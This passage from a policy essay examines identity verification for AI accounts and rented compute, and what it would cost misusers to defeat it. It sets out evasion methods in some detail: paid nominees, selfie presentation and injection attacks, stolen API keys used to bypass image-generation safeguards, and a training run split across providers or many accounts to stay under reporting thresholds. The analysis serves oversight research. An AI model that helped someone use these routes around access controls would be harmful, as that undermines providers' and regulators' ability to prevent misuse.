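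A provider can make a nominee less useful by asking for proof again later. A legitimate owner can take another selfie in a minute, but someone who bought the account has to find the nominee again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a user who passed a review on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and then lost the account. Another user said that a reviewer had accepted a Chinese passport before Anthropic revoked access. Other people with Chinese passports kept using Claude. These users may all have been who they claimed to be, so their experiences show that Anthropic reviews some accounts twice, but not that the second review catches nominees.

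*From ‘Selfies to Signals’* (2026), based on more than 200 million checks by the verification company Smile ID, found over five times as many fraud attempts at login and similar stages as at account opening. Smile ID has an interest in selling checks at those later stages, but money mules and resold AI accounts both show why those checks matter.

### Forged documents and rejected selfies

A buyer who cannot find a nominee might try a forged document. Antipov reports that people on Chinese-language forums discuss services that use AI to make fake documents. They complain about the quality and warn that the operators may be collecting customers' photographs.

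Forged documents seem to be getting rarer but more sophisticated. *The Professionalization of Fraud*, by Entrust, another identity company, puts document fraud at 2.5%, the lowest rate in the eight years Entrust has published the figure and 44% lower than two years earlier. In separate Entrust data, reported in Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks*, digital forgeries made up 35% of document fraud, up from 29% in 2024. National identity cards accounted for nearly half of all fraudulent documents and driving licences for another quarter, and Anthropic accepts both.

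Entrust can count only the forgeries it catches and records the rest as genuine documents, so the fall to 2.5% could mean that fewer people are submitting forgeries, that more forgeries are getting through, or both.

A live selfie is meant to stop somebody with a good forgery or a stolen passport. Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, published the largest recent set of figures on how people try to cheat this step, covering more than 27 million selfies that failed its tests for a live face in early 2026 (Persona, 2026). Antipov reports that 86.2% of cases were presentation attacks, in which the cheat puts something in front of the camera, such as a picture of another person. In 76.5% of cases there was no AI-generated image.

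The rest were mostly injection attacks, in which the cheat feeds an image or video to the software in place of what the camera sees. Even among these, Persona found nearly three times as many videos of real people as AI selfies. According to Biometric Update's *Persona sees ‘fraud slop’ pale next to simple presentation attacks* (2026), the company says it tends to see high-quality fakes when the target is valuable. An ordinary chatbot subscription probably attracts crude attempts, but cheats might put more effort into getting an account with access to a model that writes exploits.

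The 27 million selfies came from companies in many industries, so they are not a measure of how often people try to cheat Anthropic. They also leave out every fake that worked. Most importantly, they would not include paid nominees, who submit a real face with a matching real document. If Persona gets better at rejecting fakes, buyers have more reason to pay nominees.

In September 2026 Persona introduced a way for its clients to re-examine a suspicious identity check after the user has passed it. Antipov could not determine whether Anthropic uses this feature or how well it detects stand-ins.

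### Stolen API keys

Someone who steals an API key doesn't have to show an identity document, because the provider has already checked the customer who owns the key. Anyone who holds the key can send requests, and the provider bills the owner. Keys leak, for instance, when a programmer publishes code and forgets that the key is in it.

In July 2024 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, noticed that somebody was using paying customers' keys to make content that broke its rules. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and it announced the case in January 2025. According to Microsoft, the group had stolen keys from several businesses, written software that helped users get round the safeguards on image generation, and sold access to others. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on.

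In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It accused the network's users of making sexual images of celebrities, among other things. After the seizure, members of the group had speculated online about one another's identities, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others.

Tracing the thieves took seven months from discovery to the first names and required a lawsuit by one of the world's largest companies. The way they used the keys exposed them. The identity records from sign-up would not have helped, because they described the victims.

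A provider can act against a stolen key more easily than against a nominee. The key's owner wants the misuse to stop and can check which requests came from the business. The provider can cancel the key and issue another without closing the account. It can also accept requests only from networks it has approved, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, so that a stolen key does not work elsewhere. A nominee has no reason to complain, and the buyer uses the account from the same place from the start.

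### Firms with owners in unsupported countries

Anthropic's majority-ownership rule excludes some companies whose own registration is genuine. A subsidiary in Singapore can have a Singaporean address, bank and director and still be excluded if Chinese or Russian firms own more than half of it.

A new version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Kommersant's *Anthropic ограничит доступ к Claude для российских компаний* (2026) reports that it covers Claude on cloud platforms and through resellers, and that it applies regardless of the nationality or location of a company's staff. Anthropic presented this as a clarification. According to the Russian newspaper, Anthropic linked the stricter policy to its stock-market listing and the need to remove revenue from customers who break the regional rules.

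The rule resembles the beneficial-ownership rules that banks follow. American banks ask for the names of people who own at least 25%, but Anthropic needs no names if it can establish where the majority of the ownership sits.

Information that satisfies a bank may be no use to Anthropic. Suppose four unrelated Beijing companies each own 24% of a Singapore firm, and its local founder owns 4%. No individual owns 25% of the firm, so an American bank could properly record only the person who runs it, even though companies in an unsupported region own 96% of the shares.

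Whether a firm is over the ownership limit also depends on how indirect shares are counted. Suppose a Beijing company owns 45% of the Singapore firm directly and 30% of a holding company that has the other 55%. Multiplying along the chain, as FinCEN did in its example with Allan and Betty, gives 45% + 0.30 × 55% = 61.5%, which is over the limit. American sanctions rules instead count a holding company's shares only if the listed owner has at least half of the holding company. By that method the Beijing company owns 45%, and the firm can remain a customer.

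Either calculation requires reliable ownership records, which not every country keeps. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a national register. The shell-company experiment also suggests that an American agent might not know who the owner is.

Chinese firms have reportedly found ways around the rule. Osawa wrote in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude had quietly done well in China because businesses, from start-ups to large technology companies, circumvented the restrictions. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code in the week after Anthropic announced identity checks, but did not know whether the checks were the reason. In *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, Chang (2026) relayed reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used foreign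 entities, cloud services and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

These are press reports, and outsiders cannot tell how much the two companies used Claude or who approved it. The routes they describe would defeat different checks. A foreign subsidiary hides nothing illegal, so Anthropic has to know which company owns it. A cloud service puts another company between Anthropic and the customer, and a private network makes an employee in Hangzhou appear to be in Singapore.

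Anthropic can also look for signs that do not depend on what the customer declares. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises an allegation that Claude Code contained hidden code for detecting people in China or behind Chinese relay services. The program supposedly put information about the user's computer into the prompts without disclosing it. If this is true, Anthropic could check a customer's location even if they gave a false address. But it would also have collected the data from honest developers, and the method would lose much of its value once people knew about it.

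### What a bought identity adds to the price

Identity checks do not have to be impossible to cheat. They can work by making misuse too expensive, and a simple calculation shows when they do. If an identity costs *p* dollars, and the buyer gets *U* dollars' worth of use before the provider closes the account, then the identity adds

*c = p / U*

to the cost of each dollar of use. A $50 identity that yields $1,000 of use adds 5 cents per dollar, or 5%. If the provider closes the account after $20 of use, the same identity adds $2.50 per dollar, or 250%.

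The provider can lower *U* by detecting accounts sooner. If the buyer uses $20 a day, an account that lasts 50 days produces the 5% figure, and one that lasts a day produces the 250% figure. If the provider has a constant daily chance *q* of catching the account, the account lasts 1/*q* days on average. Raising *q* from 2% to 10% therefore cuts the average life from 50 days to ten and raises the added cost from 5% to 25%.

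Reuse works in the buyer's favour. If the same person can verify ten accounts, each account bears only a tenth of the price.

| Account lasts | Use obtained | Added cost, identity used once | Added cost, identity used for ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $20 | 250% | 25% |
| 5 days | $100 | 50% | 5% |
| 50 days | $1,000 | 5% | 0.5% |

If a person can pass a strict check ten times, and the accounts stay open for weeks, the check adds almost nothing to the cost. Companies need both to close accounts quickly and to refuse to accept the same identity again. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person meets the second condition, at least on paper. A nominee banned by one company can still go to another, unless the companies share what they know.

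Suppose the Indonesian account advertised at $336 came with a subscription that covers $1,000 of use a month at API prices. If the account lasts the month, the buyer pays 34 cents per dollar of use. If Anthropic closes it after three days, the buyer has had about $100 of use and has paid $3.36 per dollar.

Resellers are sensitive to much smaller costs. Those that charge 14 cents for a dollar's worth of Claude would have to raise their prices by about a third to cover an extra 5 cents per dollar of use. A reseller that makes 10 cents of profit per dollar of use needs at least $500 of use from each $50 identity to break even.

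An AI lab that wants training data can afford far more. If each of the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns had needed its own $50 identity, the identities would have cost $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. If the accounts had been closed ten times sooner, the campaigns would have needed 240,000 identities, which would have cost $12 million. Finding that many willing people might have been harder than finding the money, as Florêncio and Herley argued about money mules.

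Anthropic's own accounts suggest that many customers who break its rules spend a lot before they are caught. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史* ("A Short History of Claude Bans"), reports from the company's listing prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figures cover every kind of breach, and a few large companies may account for much of the money, so they do not measure how much use people got from borrowed identities.

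The model does not hold for a buyer who needs very little. Somebody planning an attack might ask twenty questions, worth perhaps a dollar. A $50 identity adds 5,000% to the cost, but $50 is still a small sum to that person, and closing the account the next day would be too late. Only a check that stops the buyer at sign-up or a safeguard that blocks the questions would help.

Closing accounts faster also means closing more of them by mistake. 袁 reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, or about one in nine. The number of wrongful bans is probably higher than 42,000, because many people do not appeal, though many of the banned accounts presumably came from automated sign-ups. One Chinese user had expected for more than a year that Anthropic would ban him for being in China, but it closed his account because its system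 had classified him as under 18.

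## Identity checks for rented computing power

Compute providers see less of what their customers do than AI companies do, but they know which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. From this they can spot someone training a frontier model, because the rental is enormous, but they can learn almost nothing about someone running a model that is already published.

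Developers measure training in operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. At the lower rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69.4 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips working for three months. The table assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour.

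| Rental | Cost | Share of a 10²⁶ run | How customers usually buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for four hours | $8 | One 17-millionth | Online, at once |
| 8 chips for a month | About $11,500 | 0.008% | Online, or by contract |
| 760 chips for three months | About $3.3 million | 2.4% | By contract |
| 32,000 chips for three months | About $139 million | 100% | By contract, well in advance |

One chip can run a small open-weight model, and eight can run some of the largest. Requiring identity checks for rentals in the last row would affect a few companies that already deal with the provider's sales staff and lawyers, while requiring them for those in the first row would affect anyone with a few dollars to spend.

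### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim's proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, responded to a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

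They argued against simply banning Chinese customers. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. They also feared that a ban would cost American companies business and push China to rely on its own chips.

Under the proposed scheme, providers would have to check the identity of any customer whose total operations reached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the threshold would have covered only a handful of models. A provider could calculate a customer's total from the chip-hours on its bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. It would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end the customer's access if the customer reached the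 threshold before the check was complete.

The records would resemble a bank's file on a company, with some additions, so companies would already have most of the details ready. The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, tax number, and list of directors and board members, along with the names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. The customer would also describe in general terms what the computing power was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it.

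Providers would keep most of this information themselves and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Signs of high risk would include being on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Other signs would be close ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, heavy data traffic to such a country, or a request for far more computing power than current frontier models use.

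Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to design the scheme with industry, revise the threshold and enforce the rules. They had studied bank reporting rules, which few banks followed from 1972 to 1985, when American regulators did little to enforce them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks reported far more, and customers tried harder to avoid the reports. The proposal therefore included fines, spot checks on companies and possibly rewards for whistleblowers.

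A fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown between eightfold and 64-fold in three years, and a threshold set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would now cover many more developers. Developers also learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that regulators could use tests of ability to adjust the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one with less computing power.

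The proposal also relied on the national register of company owners to make shell companies less useful. American companies are now exempt from the register, so a provider would have to depend more on what customers say about themselves.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 rule

In January 2021 President Trump, concerned about foreign hackers who rented American servers, ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. Egan and Heim suggested building on that order, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for frontier training. In 2023 President Biden also ordered the department to make cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that covered both requirements.

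Each American cloud company would have needed a written customer identification programme. It would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet, along with the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed and certify its programme to the department every year. The rule would not have covered American customers, but a company could not know who was American without asking. Anthropic had the same problem when the government barred foreigners from two of its models.

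The rule had no minimum transaction size and covered even free trials, so it would have applied to the $8 rental as well as the $139 million one. At the €2 to €5 per check that the prepaid card industry once quoted, checking a customer who spends $8 could cost more than the provider earns from the sale.

Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed identification programmes. The American company would have had to give the department a copy of a reseller's programme on request, and drop a reseller that failed to fix serious problems. These duties resemble a money-transfer firm's responsibility for its agents, and are stricter than anything OpenAI has published for gateways.

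Under a separate duty for AI, a cloud company would have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a deal with a foreign customer could result in a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of such models for later. Biden's order had provided a temporary one, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of fast-connected machines in a single data centre.

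The department could exempt a company from the identification programme if the company had a good enough programme to detect and deter abuse of its services. The exemption would have suited the large cloud companies, which already look for fraud and hacking, and would have rewarded them for monitoring customers' behaviour instead of collecting documents.

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere, that storing so much personal data conflicted with privacy law abroad, and that the definition of a cloud service was too wide. They also argued that serious hackers would sign up with stolen identities. The companies had a commercial interest in all of these points, but the trade in stolen keys and rented identities supports the last one. The complaint that a provider cannot tell what a customer is training was also fair. Egan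 and Heim had made the same point, noting that some chips now keep data encrypted while processing it, so even the provider cannot see it.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. His 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still finalize the identification requirements. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). There would be less need for such a bill if the rule proposed in 2024 were in force.

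### Remote use of controlled chips

Congress has concentrated on the gap in export law. The main statute does not explicitly cover remote access, as Senator Dave McCormick's office noted in December 2025 when he and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to change that. The House passed its own version, the *Remote Access Security Act*, on 12 January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's page on the bill, which then went to the Senate Banking Committee.

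The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network, as it regulates the chip's sale. It would not itself require identity checks. The definition includes "negligent" access, so a provider that never asked who its customer was might be in breach. The bill would not, however, lower the standard of proof for a crime.

The administration acted before the Senate did. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, set out a new rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule regulates the chips instead of the rental, probably because the bureau's existing powers are clearer there. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing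 power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

In export law, "knows" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding the question. The bureau also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. Overseas data centres that serve companies from the listed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

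The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

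That is a low limit for training. At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule seems to apply to the total a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries, so ten Chinese companies with 100 chips each would together exceed the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The rule is easier to enforce than the 2024 proposal because the penalty is serious. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would be serious for a company that rents out AI chips because it needs to buy the next generation. The bureau has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. It now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,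 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.

The hardest customers to identify will be those with complicated ownership. The Singapore firm described earlier, which has four unrelated Beijing shareholders with 24% each, may have no parent company. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so whether the exemption applies depends partly on what the customer says it is doing.

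The rule covers data centres outside the United States and appears to leave out chips that stay in the country. If so, it would not require a licence for a Chinese company to rent chips in Virginia, although the cloud company there would still have to comply with sanctions and other export rules. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because it refers to foreign users wherever the chip is.

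Some of the customers the rule targets had warning. On 12 November, a week before it took effect, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described companies trying to reserve capacity abroad because they feared the House bill would become law. If they signed contracts before 19 November, the data centres serving them now have to apply for licences.

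The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Congress may change the law before then. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of bills on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not published the final text by 4 December, so it was unclear how closely this part would follow the House bill.

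### Splitting a training run

Egan and Heim expected developers to copy bank customers' structuring by dividing a large project into parts below the threshold. Suppose a lab wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months without reaching a threshold of that size. It rents from ten providers, using a different company for each. Each provider supplies about 3,200 chips, bills $14 million and counts a tenth of the threshold. Experiments and restarts can raise the total to two to four times the training run, so each provider might eventually count 20% to 40% of the threshold, still below the 50% warning.

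Splitting training across sites makes it slower because chips that train one model have to exchange results. This is why developers prefer a single cluster with very fast connections. If the model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, every exchange involves at least two terabytes per site. Sending two terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds. If the chips calculate for only ten seconds between exchanges, they spend 94% of their time waiting.

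The lab can reduce the waiting by exchanging less often. With one exchange for every 1,000 seconds of calculation, the chips sit idle about 14% of the time. But the ten copies of the model become more different from one another between exchanges, so they learn less from each calculation. If that wastes another 7%, the whole run is about 80% efficient, and the same result costs 25% more, or $35 million on top of $139 million. A government that wants the model might pay this even if a company seeking a profit may refuse.

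These figures are illustrative, but developers have split training successfully on a small scale. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines from 30 independent contributors across three continents. It reported using 83% of the available computing time, and 96% when all the machines were in the United States. The run needed about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the number in the example. Training a much larger model this way would be harder, though methods have probably improved since.

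The providers in the example would each see a new company spending $14 million. Orders of that size normally go through sales staff, who want to know that the customer can pay. Each provider would also see about 150 terabytes a day leaving its data centre for another. Large AI developers also train across several sites, so this traffic isn't suspicious by itself, but it is odd for a customer that claims to be doing something else. Better methods of splitting the training send less data, which would make the pattern harder to notice.

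A lab could avoid the slow connections by splitting the run between accounts at one provider, but only if the machines share a fast network. The provider sets up that network, so it would notice that supposedly unrelated customers needed to be connected to one another. A lab could also divide the run by time, passing a half-trained model from one account to the next. This wastes very little computing power, but each account would need 32,000 chips. A threshold on total operations could miss this, whereas the November rule applies to how much computing power a data centre supplies at once. To stay below the rule's limit with H100s and still finish in three months, a Chinese lab would need more than 40 unconnected data centres, none of which could supply much to other companies from the listed countries.

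Ten providers would have to share customer information to discover the whole run. American competition law makes companies wary of doing this, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance. They also suggested private set intersection, a method that shows two companies which customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It would find a lab that used the same company name with every provider, but not one that used ten different company names. To link those companies, the providers would need to match something they shared, such as an owner or a bank account, which a nominee is paid to hide.

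Splitting the rental among more accounts makes each one harder to spot. With 1,000 accounts, each would rent 32 chips and spend about $139,000, which is ordinary for a technology company. But the lab would need 1,000 plausible customers and a fast enough connection between the 1,000 groups of chips. If every business that spends more than $100,000 had to pass an identity check, the lab would have to find 1,000 companies and 1,000 people to vouch for them. Resellers in China have run 20,000 accounts at once with an AI company, so the number of accounts alone may not stop the lab, but those accounts did not have to work together on one calculation.

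### Small and anonymous rentals

A misuser who only wants to run an open-weight model does not have to split anything. Egan and Heim deliberately left this case out. They acknowledged that less advanced models can already raise concerns about chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but thought setting the threshold low enough to catch every model would swamp the government with reports. They also limited the scheme to developing models and left the question of running them for later work.

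The smallest rentals are also the easiest to get anonymously. Besides renting from the large cloud companies, customers can use marketplaces where people rent out spare chips to strangers. Some marketplaces take cryptocurrency and ask for little more than an email address. The operator then knows which machine the customer rented, for how long, and which wallet paid. As with payments to a gateway, an investigator may be able to trace the wallet through an exchange.

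The owner of the machine might be able to see more, because whoever controls a computer can often inspect the programs on it. But many owners are individuals who never look and would have no duty to report anything they found. Customers may also worry that a stranger could read their prompts.

Regulators could treat these rentals like low-value prepaid cards and allow anonymous spending up to a limit. Under a $150 limit, close to the European one for cards, a customer could rent one chip for 75 hours. A lab would need about 927,000 such accounts for a 10²⁶-operation training run, so the limit would keep anonymous buyers out of frontier training. A student running experiments would seldom reach it.

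The same limit would not stop someone who needs $8 of computing power to ask an open-weight model twenty dangerous questions. Even a limit of zero would depend on enforcement against thousands of small sellers, which is where the European rule on large cash payments failed. A regulator could fine a marketplace with an office and a bank account, but it would have trouble finding every person renting out a few chips from a garage.

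## Where users go when a route is closed

If a chip-rental marketplace starts asking for passports, some of its anonymous customers will rent from a seller who doesn't ask, and others will give up. The value of the check depends largely on how many do each. Criminologists have measured for decades how often crime moves elsewhere when it becomes harder to commit, and economists have more recently tracked where money goes after banking rules tighten.

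### How often crime moves

Blocking a crime in one place sometimes pushes it to another, a side effect called displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of "situational" measures, which make a particular crime harder to commit, for example by tightening security at cash machines, instead of trying to reform the criminal. Researchers checked for side effects 574 times across these evaluations and found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found the reverse, called diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell in places, or against targets, that the measure did not cover. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the size of the effects, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction.

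The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Two reviewers had to judge whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the same centre, breaks the results down by type.

| Where crime might move | Checks | Displacement found | Benefits spread |
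|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half of these checks were of nearby places, where benefits spread most often. Someone turned away by an AI company is more likely to change target, by going to another company, or method, by using a reseller or a borrowed identity. The rows for those two changes cover only 129 checks, with displacement in 37 (29%) and a spread of benefits in 25 (19%), so the evidence most relevant to AI is thinner and less encouraging than the headline figures. Later reviews of police work in small high-crime areas again found that neighbouring streets improved at least as often as they got worse, but they were also mainly about geography.

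Offenders often stay put because moving takes effort. A burglar who knows certain streets would have to learn the escape routes in a new area. Career criminals and people who need money for drugs are more likely to make the effort than opportunists. After police cracked down on street prostitution in one part of London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had sold sex because it was an easy way to make money, and they stopped once it became harder.

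New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and evaluators found no increase in the other crimes they looked at. This is encouraging for identity checks, but a cheque fraudster has to pass as the account holder, so an identity check blocks the crime itself. Someone blocked by a check on an AI account can look for the same tool elsewhere.

Looking elsewhere is also much easier online, where a rival chatbot is a few clicks away, so criminological studies probably understate displacement among AI users. They may understate it even for crime, because evaluators can miss offenders who switch to poorly recorded offences such as internet fraud. An AI user who switches to a model on a private machine would be just as hard to count.

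### Where the money went

Money can relocate more easily than burglars can, and economists have found signs that it does. In *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024) studied what happened in the United States after Caribbean financial havens tightened their rules, mostly in 2009. They scored each haven's compliance from 0 to 3 on each of 49 recommendations, divided the total by the maximum of 147, and found that compliance rose most sharply in 2009.

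The study used leaked documents from offshore firms, such as the Panama Papers, to count each American county's links to offshore havens in 2004. If launderers who lost their offshore accounts switched to front companies at home, the counties with the most links should have gained the most businesses, and they did. According to RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary of the study, counties with more links cut them by 3% and gained about 0.6% more businesses. Scaled up to the whole country, that is roughly 47,000 extra firms worth $14 billion, or about $300,000 each.

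The evidence is indirect, because nobody observed a front company. The growth was strongest in drug-trafficking areas and in trades that handle a lot of cash, and the new firms had few workers and unusually high revenue per worker. Cash purchases of property also rose. The study found no similar shift in investment by listed companies, which suggests that ordinary tax planning was not the cause. But 2009 was also the low point of a recession, and the exposed counties were concentrated on the coasts and in financial centres. The study controlled for other differences between counties, though the exposed counties might have recovered at a different pace anyway.

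Even if laundering explains the whole effect, the study cannot show what share of the money moved. It measures the loss in offshore links and the gain in businesses, and neither can be converted into the other. Nearly all the money may have returned to domestic businesses, or most launderers may have given up while a minority opened 47,000 laundromats and restaurants.

*The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compares US counties that the government had designated as drug-trafficking areas with other counties after anti-money-laundering enforcement tightened in 2012, the year HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion. In the designated counties, small banks shrank and large ones grew, while the number of branches stayed about the same. Compliance cost small banks an average of 0.83% of their assets, compared with 0.08% for large ones, because much of the cost does not depend on a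 bank's size.

Here the enforcement moved business between banks, including a lot of lawful business. Lending in the affected counties did not fall overall, and small businesses there grew. The study found no evidence that enforcement changed local crime, or that cash-heavy businesses suitable for laundering accounted for the growth. The study covers a different reform from the Caribbean one, so both studies can be right. But more small firms in a drug-trafficking county may only mean that a large bank has started lending there, which is a reason for caution about the 47,000.

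For AI, the cost figures suggest that compulsory identity checks would burden small providers most. Users might then end up at a few large companies, which could help oversight but hurt competition.

Colombia offers the clearest evidence that a rule can keep money out of banks. In 2008 it required banks to adopt a system for managing laundering risk. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams used police seizures of cocaine to identify the municipalities with the most trafficking, and compared bank deposits there with deposits elsewhere. After the rule, deposit growth fell by about 12% of its earlier average for each standard deviation of exposure to the drug trade.

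The fall came about 18 months after the rule took effect, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases. Banks evidently did little about the rule until it was enforced. The study did not follow the money after it left, so some of it may have gone into cash, property or other countries. The study also found that banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas cut their lending in places with little or no trafficking, and that small firms that borrowed from them lost sales and investment.

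### The dispute over whether the rules work

These studies cover particular reforms, but critics also charge that the whole system achieves almost nothing. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimated that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. By his figures, given in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites a lower estimate of compliance spending, more than $200 billion for 2023, which would still be nearly 70 times the amount intercepted.

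The blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (Moneyness, 2023) argues that interception is the wrong measure because the rules also make crime more expensive. It draws on the records of six brokerage operations that Dutch police broke up between 2003 and 2011. The brokers sent drug money to Colombia in suitcases, typically €300,000 at a time. Changing small notes into €500 notes cost 3%, couriers took 2% to 3%, and flights added 0.5%. Lost shipments, management and profit brought the total to between 10% and 15%, or €30,000 to €45,000 a suitcase. A bank transfer at 0.5% would have cost €1,500. The post treats the difference as a tax that the rules impose on traffickers even when no money is seized.

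If every criminal paid 10%, the tax on Pol's $3 trillion would be $300 billion a year, a hundred times the sum intercepted and about equal to his estimate of compliance costs. That is an upper guess, because the six brokers moved bulky cash across an ocean and were the ones the police caught. Colella and colleagues cite fees of up to 8% for laundering through financial firms, and criminals who walk into a careless bank pay much less. One reader of the blog post pointed out that the fees go to other criminals, so the criminal economy as a whole keeps the money. The tax does some good only if it deters some crimes.

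Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. This goes against the tax argument, since a growing tax should raise launderers' prices, but it does not rule out a tax that has stayed the same for years. They also found evidence that the system helps police pursue criminal organisations. The rules may therefore be poor at deterring launderers but still useful for tracing them, and an interception rate does not measure either effect.

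Some of the failure is due to banks that did not follow the rules. TD Bank pleaded guilty to felony charges in 2024 after leaving $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over ten years, though The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) notes that the bank's programme had looked adequate on paper. The same article reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, could not establish how effective American efforts are because the agencies do not collect the necessary information. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) concludes that the system "seems far from effective" but concedes that its efficacy is hard to measure. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks by outcomes instead of procedures, which is sensible but will be difficult until somebody measures the outcomes.

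### Registering prepaid phones

Prepaid SIM cards resemble AI accounts more closely than bank accounts do. They are cheap, millions of people use them for ordinary purposes, and a few use them to plan crimes. Many governments require buyers to show identification.

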